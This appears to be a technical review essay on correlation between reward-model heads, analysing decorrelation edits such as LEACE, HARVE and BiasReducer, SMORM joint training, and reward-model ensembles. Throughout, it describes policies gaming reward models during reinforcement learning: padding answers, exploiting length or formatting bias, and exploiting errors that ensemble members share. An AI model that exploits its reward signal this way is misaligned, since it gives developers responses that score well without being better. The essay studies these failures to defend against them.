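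Without centring, the matrix $M$ contains no information about which response people preferred, because swapping the two responses turns $z$ into $-z$ and leaves $zz^\top$ unchanged. With centring, preferences affect $M$ only through the average of $z$. The heads therefore describe the main ways responses to a prompt differ. Preferences enter later, when someone decides whether a high score on a head is good or bad and how much weight to give that head.

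Luo and colleagues justify the eigenvectors by approximating the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss for small score differences. They describe the connection to principal component analysis as approximate, but a more serious problem is that the derivation leaves $c$ unspecified in $1 - \sigma(x) \approx \tfrac12 + cx$, when $c = -\tfrac14$. With their penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the weights, the best head must satisfy $-\tfrac14 Mw = 2\lambda w$. Since $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution is $w = 0$. Centring has removed the average difference between preferred and rejected responses, which is what a Bradley–Terry head would learn from. The case for these heads therefore depends on the experiments.

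Those experiments used about 550,000 preference pairs and kept the 100 heads with the largest eigenvalues. To adapt to an attribute, the team weighted each head by $e^{-\text{loss}}$, measuring the loss on 5 labelled pairs for RPR, a benchmark of personalised preferences, and 15 for RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The table gives accuracy in percent and shows the better result where the team tried two kinds of random heads.

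| Backbone | Benchmark | One trained head | 100 random heads | 100 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemma 2B reward model | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B chatbot | RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B chatbot | RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

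The principal components did best in every row. The comparison with the single head favours them, though, because that head wasn't adapted to the labelled pairs. Random heads were, and on the Gemma 2B reward model they achieved 72% of the improvement on RPR. An ensemble of *trained* heads that was also adapted scored only 72.1% there, barely better than a single head, and Luo and colleagues suggest that its heads were too similar. This is reasonable evidence that varied heads help when developers have to fit a mixture from a handful of examples, but it doesn't show that zero correlation is ideal.

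The heads also have no names. Luo and colleagues identified what a head captures by checking which one was most accurate on each attribute, without inspecting the heads individually. With the Gemma 2B reward model, head 9 was the most accurate for humour, at 96.4%, and tied for the most accurate for user-friendliness, at 79.8%. Head 12 was the most accurate for storytelling and linguistic creativity. Picking the best of 100 heads on about 80 test pairs inflates these figures, although luck alone would rarely produce an accuracy much above 65%.

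Scores for named attributes have to be mixtures of these heads, and mixtures can correlate even when the heads don't. If two attributes use weights $k_i$ and $m_i$, the covariance between their score differences is $\sum_i k_i m_i \lambda_i$. The fitted weights for storytelling and humour correlated at about 0.87. The correlation between attributes has therefore moved from the heads to the weights that combine them, where it is at least easy to inspect.

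During reinforcement learning, the heads stay orthogonal but may stop being eigenvectors for the new responses. Changes in variance along the components don't create correlation, so the shift from 9 to 4 that made the whitened heads correlated would leave two principal components uncorrelated. Changes that make two components vary together do create a correlation. Pooling responses from different stages of training can also create one if both average scores rise. For example, if two scores are uncorrelated with variance 1 both early and late in training, but both averages rise by 2 in between, then pooling equal numbers of early and late responses gives a correlation of 0.5. Luo and colleagues didn't train a policy, so how much these effects matter in practice is unknown.

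### Subtracting one score from another

Developers who already have named heads can correct them one at a time, as ArmoRM does by subtracting a multiple $\lambda_i$ of the verbosity score from each score $r_i$. For the ordinary Pearson correlation, the coefficient that removes the correlation with verbosity is the slope from a regression of one score on the other:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbosity}})}{\mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{verbosity}})} .$$

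Wang and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation instead, measured on UltraFeedback, so they had to find each $\lambda_i$ numerically.

The subtraction also changes the correlation between the other heads, but only the part that verbosity explains. If helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.8 and each correlates with verbosity at 0.6, the adjusted scores correlate at $(0.8 - 0.36)/(1 - 0.36)$, or 0.69. The total reward may still correlate with verbosity. If each score has zero Pearson correlation with verbosity, a fixed weighted sum of the scores does too, but ArmoRM's weights vary with the prompt, and zero rank correlation for each score doesn't guarantee zero rank correlation for even a fixed sum.

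ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. ArmoRM also adds the 19 heads and the gating network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verbosity adjustment.

The coefficients remove the correlation only on responses like those in UltraFeedback. Suppose a score and verbosity both have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5 there, so $\lambda = 0.5$. If their correlation rises to 0.8 on the policy's responses, the adjusted score still correlates with verbosity at 0.45, and longer answers again tend to get more reward. If their correlation falls to 0.2 instead, the adjusted score correlates with verbosity at −0.29, which rewards the policy for short answers.

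### Which direction to remove from a trained head

Recent methods edit the weight vector by removing a direction from it, and the choice of direction determines whether the correlation goes away. Let $a$ be the value of some attribute, such as length, and let $C = \mathrm{Cov}(h, a)$ be the vector of covariances between each feature and that attribute. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w \cdot h,\; a) = w \cdot C .$$

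The covariance is zero exactly when $w$ is orthogonal to the covariance direction $C$. Orthogonality to the attribute's own weight vector does not guarantee this. If the attribute is another head's score, $a = v \cdot h$, then $C = \Sigma v$, which points in the same direction as $v$ only if $v$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$.

Removing a direction $u$ from a head $w$ means replacing $w$ with $w - \frac{w \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u$, which is orthogonal to $u$. This replacement guarantees zero covariance for every starting head only if $u$ is parallel to $C$.

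There is another way to make the head orthogonal to $C$. LEACE, a method for linear concept erasure that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes an attribute's linear trace from the features while changing them as little as possible. Applied to the features that a reward head reads, it has the same effect as changing the head to

$$w' = w - \frac{w \cdot C}{C^\top \Sigma^{-1} C}\,\Sigma^{-1} C .$$

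When the attribute is another head's score, $\Sigma^{-1}C = v$, and the formula subtracts that score multiplied by the regression slope from the previous section. ArmoRM's adjustment is therefore the same edit as LEACE if it uses Pearson correlation. Among edits that give zero covariance, this one changes the scores least, whereas removing $C$ changes the weights least.

The example uses three uncorrelated features with variances 9, 1 and 1, a length head $(1, 1, 0)$ and a reward head $(1, 0, 1)$. The last column shows the result if the policy's responses reduce the first feature's variance to 4.

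| Edit | Edited reward head | Correlation with length score | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Remove the length head's direction | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Remove the covariance direction (9, 1, 0) | (0.01, −0.11, 1) | 0 | −0.03 |
| Subtract 0.9 × length score (LEACE) | (0.1, −0.9, 1) | 0 | −0.16 |

Making the reward head orthogonal to the length head leaves a correlation of 0.68, while LEACE and removing the covariance direction both eliminate it. LEACE preserves more of the original reward, with a correlation of 0.44 between old and new scores, compared with 0.35 for the other edit. Removing the covariance direction works better after this particular shift because it leaves little weight on the first two features. Neither edit would help if the third feature, which was unrelated to length in the original data, started to vary with length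 in the policy's responses.

To decorrelate several heads, developers could treat each finished head's score as the attribute to remove from later heads. This is the Gram–Schmidt procedure with $u^\top \Sigma v$ in place of the dot product, so the result again depends on the order of the heads. Whitening the scores instead treats all heads alike.

### HARVE: removing the difference between hacked and good responses

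*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) edits single-head reward models. It introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one with a deliberate flaw, such as invented authority or missing caveats. For the legal and policy questions, the hacked responses average almost the same length as the good ones, so a length correction wouldn't catch them.

For each reward model, they picked the three or four types of flaw that it handled worst. They took the training pairs where the model preferred the hacked response and averaged the hacked response's features minus the good one's. With the resulting directions as the columns of a matrix, they computed the projection $P$ onto their span and edited the head:

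$$w' = w - \alpha P w .$$

This average difference is also a covariance direction, but for a narrow attribute. If $a$ is 1 for hacked responses and 0 for good ones, and there are equally many of each, then $\mathrm{Cov}(h, a)$ is a quarter of the difference between the two averages. At $\alpha = 1$, the edit therefore gives zero covariance between the score and the hacked label on the pairs used to find the direction. It doesn't guarantee zero covariance with length or confidence across ordinary responses. The direction also comes from only about 20 training pairs per type of flaw, and fewer after discarding the pairs the model got right.

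Liu and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for each model and chose values from 1.10 to 2.50, all past the point of zero covariance. Along the removed directions, the edited head's component is $1 - \alpha$ times the original's. For RM-Mistral, where $\alpha$ is 2.50, the edited head therefore penalises those directions 1.5 times as strongly as the original rewarded them.

In *HARVE*'s results table, average accuracy across eight reward models rose from 62.3% to 86.2% on held-out pairs with the targeted flaws. (The paper's text gives a gain of 21.1 points, but the table implies 24.0.) The better of two fine-tuning baselines gained only 7.3 points on average. On the other types of flaw, accuracy rose by an average of 1.0 point. It fell for three of the eight models, by up to 1.9 points, although the text describes an improvement for all eight.

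The method raised accuracy by an average of 5.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better response has the plainer style. RM-Mistral alone gained 20.7 points, and the median gain was 3.7. For GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on chat rose from 32% to 64%, but accuracy on maths fell from 36% to 29%. The team also considered RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$, so it isn't an independent test.

The team didn't train a policy with the edited models. Overcorrection could be a particular problem in policy training. One of the targeted flaws is the removal of appropriate caveats, so a head that penalises the corresponding direction too heavily might reward the policy for adding unnecessary ones. A policy may also find flaws other than the three or four targeted.

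### BiasReducer: removing the covariance with an attribute

In September 2026, Shuang Liu, who also led the work on HARVE, published a method that uses the covariance direction for ordinary attributes. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, consider seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. They first train a small encoder that turns a feature vector into one number per attribute, using both measurements such as word counts and responses rewritten to have more or less of the attribute. They then estimate $C_a$, the covariance between the features and that number, on ordinary responses. The edit is

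$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a ,$$

which gives zero covariance at $\lambda = 1$. For each attribute, the team chose the $\lambda$ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points.

For a new dataset, the method uses the responses and their scores to choose which attributes to edit, without needing to know which responses people preferred. One version edits a single attribute, and BiasReducer-M edits up to four.

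The choice of direction made a large difference. Removing the covariance direction for a single attribute raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on three benchmarks. Removing the vector that the team's model uses to reconstruct the attribute in the features raised it by only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points. This fits the derivation, but part of the reason may be that the second vector was already nearly orthogonal to the reward head, so removing it hardly changed the scores.

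The edits remove covariance with the encoder's number, which is an imperfect measure of the attribute. On held-out pairs, the number and the attribute correlated at 0.55 on average. A score uncorrelated with such a number could still correlate with the attribute at up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.55^2}$, or 0.84. BiasReducer-M also applies its edits one after another, so unless their directions are orthogonal, a later edit can bring back some of the covariance that an earlier one removed. HARVE avoids this by removing the whole span of its directions at once.

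| | HARVE | BiasReducer-M |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models tested | 8 | 5 |
| Accuracy on targeted flaws or style conflicts (%) | 62.3 → 86.2 | 32.8 → 50.8 |
| Average gain on hard RM-Bench pairs (points) | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Reported cost | Up to 1.9 points on other flaws | Capped at 2 points on ordinary pairs |
| Policy trained with the edited model | No | Yes |

The accuracies in the second row come from different benchmarks and aren't comparable. BiasReducer-M's figure is for 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always picked the shorter response would score 100%, so a high score can't show whether a length bias was removed or reversed. This matters because $\lambda$ can go as high as 2. For one small Skywork model, the single-attribute edit gained 4.0 points at $\lambda = 1$ and 16.4 points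 at the stronger setting chosen by the team's tuning rule. Two other models gained 10 to 12 points more at the tuned setting than at $\lambda = 1$, while the remaining two did better at $\lambda = 1$. Averaged over the five models, exact decorrelation gave 12.6 of the 15.7 points on this benchmark, and it did slightly better than the tuned settings on RM-Bench.

Liu and colleagues report the cap on lost accuracy but not how much accuracy each edited model lost on ordinary pairs, so it's hard to compare how much accuracy the two methods lose.

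Their reinforcement learning test is the most direct evidence on what happens when responses shift. They trained one policy with the original RM-Mistral and another with the edited version, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the policies' responses to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose (%) | Average words |
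|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55 | 291 |

The edited reward model led to much less padding with no visible loss of quality, so the correction evidently still worked to some extent after 80 rounds of training. But the test was favourable, because the edits had improved RM-Mistral more than any other model on style conflicts. The team also didn't measure the covariance at the end of training. The method can choose new attributes to edit as the responses change, and samples of 100 pairs led to the same choice as the full data 89% of the time. But the directions and strengths still come from the original data, so $C_a$ could become out of date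 as the policy's responses change.

### Correcting for correlation when combining the scores

Other methods leave the scores correlated and adjust how the policy learns from them. GRPO subtracts the group average from each response's total reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the total. The variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so positively correlated rewards already lead to smaller updates. *CORRGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) replaces those covariances with correlations, so that a reward with a large numerical range doesn't dominate the sum. With two rewards, the divisor is 2 if they are perfectly correlated and about 1.41 if they are uncorrelated. This changes the size of the update but not the ranking of the responses, so two heads that measure the same thing still count twice. In tests on programming problems, average accuracy was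 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than with GRPO, but the rewards were mostly automatic checks, such as whether the code ran, not heads of a reward model. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses double counting more directly by lowering the weight of redundant rewards when training a medical chatbot. CorrGRPO recomputes the correlations for every group, so they stay current but are noisy. The Quark system adapts its weights during training but uses frozen reference statistics to put the rewards on a common scale, which keeps the scale stable even if the policy's responses have moved away from the reference.

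## When is correlation between heads worth keeping?

Correlation between heads is worth keeping when the attributes they score are correlated, or when several heads have the same target. Forcing such heads to give uncorrelated scores makes them less accurate, and the minimum loss of accuracy depends only on how correlated the targets are. The correlation worth removing comes from shared errors, as when two heads both reward confident phrasing. Correlated targets and shared errors both raise the correlation between scores, so a developer can't tell from that correlation alone which is present.

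### What uncorrelated scores cost

Suppose two heads have targets $t_1$ and $t_2$, each scaled to have variance 1, with a correlation of $\rho$. The heads' scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ also have variance 1, but they are uncorrelated. To see how closely they can follow their targets, rewrite the sum of the two correlations:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,t_1)+\mathrm{Cov}(r_2,t_2) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1+r_2,\;t_1+t_2)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1-r_2,\;t_1-t_2).$$

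A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Both $r_1+r_2$ and $r_1-r_2$ have variance 2, while $t_1+t_2$ has variance $2(1+\rho)$ and $t_1-t_2$ has variance $2(1-\rho)$. The average correlation between a score and its target is therefore at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\rho}+\sqrt{1-\rho}}{2}.$$

This limit applies to any scores, from any backbone. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, prove a more general result for whitening any number of variables with correlation matrix $P$. The correlations between each original variable and its whitened version sum to at most the trace of $P^{1/2}$, and only the whitening matrix $P^{-1/2}$, applied to the standardised variables, achieves this maximum. With two variables, this gives the limit above, so the limit is attainable.

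The table shows the best that two equally accurate heads can do. The last column gives the share of random response pairs that a head would rank in the same order as its label, assuming scores and labels are normally distributed.

| Correlation between labels | Best correlation with own label | Variance left unexplained | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.991 | 2% | 96% |
| 0.50 | 0.966 | 7% | 92% |
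| 0.85 | 0.874 | 24% | 84% |
| 0.90 | 0.847 | 28% | 82% |
| 0.94 | 0.819 | 33% | 81% |
| 1.00 | 0.707 | 50% | 75% |

Helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of only 0.26 in HelpSteer, so decorrelating their heads barely reduces accuracy. But decorrelating helpfulness from correctness, which have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, would make even otherwise perfect heads misrank about a fifth of response pairs. ODIN lost only 0.9 points of accuracy, but it had the easier task of separating quality from length.

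Decorrelating the heads in order, which Kessy and colleagues call Cholesky whitening, preserves the first attribute's score but makes the second's less accurate. At $\rho = 0.94$, the second score would correlate with its label at only $\sqrt{1-0.94^2}$, or 0.34, and would rank 61% of pairs correctly.

Keeping heads uncorrelated reduces their accuracy more as the number of heads grows. If every pair of attributes correlates at 0.85, the best average correlation between heads and their attributes falls from 0.874 with two heads to 0.73 with five.

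Most of the cost comes from insisting on a correlation of exactly zero. If the two scores may correlate at $c$, the same argument raises the limit to

$$\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{(1+c)(1+\rho)}+\sqrt{(1-c)(1-\rho)}\Big).$$

If two labels correlate at 0.94, reducing the correlation between their scores to 0.8 still allows each score to correlate with its label at up to 0.99. Reducing it to 0.5 lowers that limit to 0.94. A developer who suspects some excess correlation can therefore remove a little of it with little loss of accuracy, even without knowing exactly how much is excess.

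### Real correlation, halo effects and shared cues

The limit measures accuracy against the labels, so it matters only to the extent that the labels are right. Some correlation between the labels is unavoidable. A wrong answer to a factual question is rarely helpful, so helpfulness and correctness should correlate. Zhang and colleagues make the more general point that better responses tend to be better in several ways.

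Raters can add correlation of their own, as when an annotator scores everything high. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described a similar pattern, the halo effect, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on separate traits were too strongly correlated. An officer who thought well of a man tended to rate him highly on every trait.

A simple model shows how large this effect would have to be. Let each rating be the true quality plus a halo that the rater adds to both attributes, $t_i = q_i + g$. If the qualities have variance 1 and correlation $\rho_q$, and the halo has variance $s^2$, the ratings correlate at

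$$\frac{\rho_q+s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2. Halo effects alone probably don't explain this correlation, though they may contribute. They would have to account for 88% of the variance in the ratings to raise a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.94, and 40% to raise a true correlation of 0.9 that far.

Independent mistakes lower the correlation. If $\rho_q = 0.6$ and both the halo and each attribute's own noise have variance 0.5, the ratings correlate at 0.55, slightly below the true value. A label correlation can therefore be close to the true value even when the ratings contain a substantial halo.

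With several annotators per response, developers can estimate the halo by comparing one annotator's helpfulness rating with *another* annotator's correctness rating. One rater's general impression can't leak into the other's rating. For annotators $A$ and $B$, the corrected correlation is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t_1^A,\,t_2^B)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Cov}(t_1^A,\,t_1^B)\;\mathrm{Cov}(t_2^A,\,t_2^B)}} .$$

In the example above this gives $0.6/1 = 0.6$, the true value. HelpSteer2 would suit this test, given the individual annotators' ratings.

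The test fails if both annotators respond to the same misleading cue. Suppose neat formatting makes everyone rate a response as more helpful and more correct. The halo is then the same for $A$ and $B$, and the corrected correlation still includes it. This kind of halo also does more damage to a reward model than one caused by a rater's good mood, because the heads can learn to predict it from formatting features, whereas the rater's mood is unrelated to the response.

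One can look for such cues by rewriting responses so that the formatting changes but the facts don't. If the correctness score rises, the correctness head has learned the cue. If the helpfulness score rises too, the increase may be partly justified, since good formatting can make an answer easier to use.

Ratings from language models may be especially prone to this, because a model's biases are consistent enough for another model to learn. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model can inherit these biases and pass them on to the policy. They point out that with Gemma 2B as the backbone, attribute heads trained on 20,000 human-rated responses from HelpSteer2 scored 55.8% on RewardBench, while heads trained on 240,000 GPT-rated responses from UltraFeedback scored 50.6%. But in their Mistral 7B results, the UltraFeedback heads scored higher, at 76.3% compared with 66.0% for HelpSteer2, so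 the comparison doesn't settle which source is better.

### A reward model that relies on correlated heads

SMORM (Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model), a hybrid reward model that Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to an orthogonality constraint. Joint training is meant to let the preference head and the attribute heads benefit from each other's data, and the theory assumes that the two kinds of head are positively correlated.

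The assumption is weaker than it sounds. Let $\mu$ be the average feature vector of preferred responses minus that of rejected ones, and let $w_i$ be the weights that least squares would give attribute $i$. The theorem requires that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\cdot\mu \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Each term is the average amount by which attribute head $i$ scores the preferred response above the rejected one. So the sum of the attribute scores has to favour the preferred response on average. The attribute heads don't have to correlate with one another, and some may favour the rejected response. Developers can check this by scoring some preference pairs.

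The first theorem then states that for every response

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\cdot h \;\ge\; c\,(w_S\cdot h)-\varepsilon ,$$

where $w_S$ is the preference head and $c$ is non-negative. A response with a high preference score can't have too low an average attribute score. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why a policy trained on the preference head alone did about as well as one trained on all the heads.

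But $\varepsilon$ can be very large. It is proportional to the maximum length of a feature vector divided by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix of the feature differences. With a maximum length of 64 and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.0001$, that ratio is 6,400. HelpSteer2 ratings run from 0 to 4, so a bound with an $\varepsilon$ of that size wouldn't rule out any rating. Even with a small $\varepsilon$, the response with the higher lower bound wouldn't necessarily have the higher attribute score.

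The second theorem is about accuracy. Every label provides some information about the backbone's parameters, so adding attribute ratings to the preference data should make the estimates of those parameters less variable, assuming that one backbone can fit both kinds of label without bias. Zhang and colleagues use positive correlation to argue that the gain is strictly positive. But in their proof, the gain from attribute $k$ depends on the square of $g_0\cdot g_k$, where $g_0$ and $g_k$ are the gradients of the preference score and the attribute score with respect to the backbone's parameters. A negative dot product would therefore help as much as a positive one of the same size, and the attribute would add nothing in the direction of $g_0$ only if the two gradients were perpendicular.

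Perpendicular gradients and orthogonal heads are different conditions. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the parameters, then $g_0\cdot g_k = w_S^\top JJ^\top w_k$. This has the same form as the covariance formula, with $JJ^\top$ in place of $\Sigma$, so orthogonal weight vectors can still share information through the backbone.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, in percent. The Gemma backbone has 2 billion parameters, and the Mistral backbone has 7 billion.

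| Backbone and data | Preference head alone | Ensemble of three | Preference head in SMORM | Attribute heads alone | Attribute heads in SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
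| Mistral, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training improved the preference head by 3.5 to 9.3 points, compared with 0.3 to 2.8 for an ensemble of three separately trained reward models. It improved the attribute heads by 4.4 to 13.9 points. An 8-billion-parameter version equalled ArmoRM's average of 90.4% across RewardBench's four main categories, using 20,000 rated responses instead of about 585,000. (The abstract's claim that a 7B model outperforms a 70B one is true by 0.2 points.)

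Part of the gain must come from extra data, because SMORM trains on both datasets and each baseline on only one. The preference baselines also come from an earlier paper. Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They built the preference pairs from the attribute ratings, so they added no new labels. The attribute heads improved from 51.3% to 56.8% with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0% to 56.3% with UltraFeedback. Joint training therefore seems to help by itself, but these models were all weak, since guessing would score 50%.

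Joint training also made the style scores steadier. On RM-Bench pairs whose responses have the same style but differ in key information, the variance of the difference in scores fell from 1.29 to 0.11 for complexity and from 0.55 to 0.08 for verbosity. The average margin in favour of the better response rose from 0.08 to 0.43 for helpfulness and from 0.00 to 0.43 for correctness. The helpfulness and correctness heads may have become more alike while both became more useful, but the paper doesn't report their correlation.

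To test resistance to reward hacking, the team trained policies on prompts unlike those used for the reward model. A larger reward model, trained on data from the same source as the prompts, supplied "gold" scores as a stand-in for true quality. Gold scores rose throughout for SMORM, but for ODIN they fell during PPO training and rose modestly when the team used ODIN to pick the best of several responses. In a separate comparison on 500 prompts, GPT-4o rated responses from SMORM's policy above those from a policy trained with an ordinary reward model 71% to 76% of the time.

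The team also tracked the attribute scores as the policies trained. With an ordinary reward model, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM, all five rose. These scores came from SMORM's own attribute heads, so they aren't an independent check on its policy. But they illustrate why correlated heads can be useful as monitors. Attributes that rise together on ordinary responses may diverge once a policy starts exploiting the reward, which a single combined score would hide.

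These experiments support sharing a backbone, which usually leaves the heads correlated. But none of them varied the correlation between heads, so they don't show that the correlation itself caused the improvement. Adding an orthogonality or covariance penalty to SMORM would test this directly.

### Several heads with the same target

The heads of an ensemble all predict the same target, so their scores should be correlated. If $k$ heads were uncorrelated, their average correlation with the target could be at most $1/\sqrt{k}$, so five such heads could explain an average of at most 20% of its variance each.

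What an ensemble needs is uncorrelated *errors*. If each head's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors correlate at $\rho_e$, the error of the average score has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho_e+\frac{1-\rho_e}{k}\Big).$$

With five heads and $\rho_e = 0.2$, averaging removes 64% of the error variance. With $\rho_e = 0.8$ it removes only 16%, and adding more heads could never remove more than 20%. The spread of the scores doesn't reveal the shared error either, because that error shifts all the heads' scores together. A policy that exploits it would get a high average score with close agreement between the heads.

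Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this in practice. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Their accuracy on familiar data was almost the same, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and chatbot replies, and reinforcement learning made the models disagree more.

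Ensembles of five reward models reduced reward hacking compared with single models, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds reduced it more than those that differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated it. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chatbots overused formulaic answer formats. The models in each ensemble had similar weaknesses, so none of them penalized these outputs.

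Heads on one backbone share even more than models with the same pretraining. If the backbone is frozen and the heads train on the same data with some weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, and every head converges to it whatever its starting weights. There is also a limit to what averaging can do. The average of several linear heads is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\cdot h=\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\Big)\cdot h ,$$

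which is just another linear head. Training several heads may improve a backbone that trains with them, but afterwards a developer who uses only the average could replace them all with one. The separate heads matter only if the developer uses their spread, median or minimum.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used the lowest reward from three heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter backbone. Over three random seeds, the resulting policies reached gold scores similar to those from an ensemble of three full reward models, and both methods avoided the decline seen with a single reward model. The shared version needed one epoch of reward-model training, while the full ensemble needed three per member. They suggest that more than three heads might add more noise than useful variety.

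Taking the minimum score can go wrong because Bradley–Terry scores have arbitrary offsets. If one head adds 5 to all its scores on a prompt, that head will not affect the minimum there. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. Ahmed and colleagues describe using the ordinary loss, so offsets could have affected their minimum.

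Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (a different Zhang from SMORM's), compared linear heads with a design that needs slightly more resources, in which each member also gets its own LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices that adjust the backbone's layers. With three members and their scores averaged, policies trained using the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 4.20 for linear heads, a gap of about one standard error. *UMM-RM* (2025), which introduces a reward model that merges several experts into one, cites this study as showing that LoRA ensembles are more effective against reward hacking. That is plausible, since the LoRA ensemble also did best on AlpacaEval under PPO, but the MT-Bench scores are weak evidence for it. The study also found that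 subtracting the spread from the average made little difference, as one would expect if the members rarely disagreed.

### Pushing ensemble members apart

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tried to make five LoRA members disagree more. They stack one of the two adapter matrices from every member into a single matrix $A$ and train the ensemble to increase

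$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F},$$

where the nuclear norm $\lVert A\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values and $\lVert A\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is largest when all the singular values are equal, which happens when the rows are orthogonal and have the same length. So this is an orthogonality penalty in another form. For two rows of length 1 with cosine $c$, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{1+c}+\sqrt{1-c}$, the same expression as in the limit on uncorrelated scores, with the cosine in place of the correlation.

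Zhai and colleagues compared the ensembles on human preferences with Llama 2 7B and on summaries with a much smaller OPT model:

| Backbone | One fully fine-tuned model | LoRA ensemble | LoRA ensemble with diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| OPT | 69.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

The diversity term raised accuracy by one point with Llama and not at all with OPT. The paper also reports slightly better calibration with Llama, but its calibration errors of 0.48 to 0.52 are implausibly high for models that are right about 70% of the time. The paper appears to group pairs by the signed score difference, so nearly every group would contain only correct or only incorrect predictions, and the reported errors would be poor measures of calibration.

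As a policy moved away from its starting point, the ordinary ensemble's spread, its measure of uncertainty, rose quickly and then stopped distinguishing good responses from over-optimised ones. With the diversity term, the spread rose more gradually. But policies trained on the diverse ensemble's average score still became over-optimised, and the problem went away only when Zhai and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the spread from the reward. Their main policy comparison is with a single fully fine-tuned reward model, so it doesn't show how much the diversity term contributed.

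The argument for orthogonal weights is stronger for an ensemble than for attribute heads. Suppose one feature determines quality and a second is constant in the training data. Heads with weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are orthogonal, yet their scores on the training responses differ only by a constant. If a policy later produces responses that change the second feature, the heads disagree, and the developer can use that disagreement to detect unfamiliar responses. An ensemble is meant to provide this signal, but in attribute heads the extra weight on the second feature is a nuisance. A trainable backbone could still change the features to cancel the constraint's effect, and the heads would still share any error in how they use the first feature.

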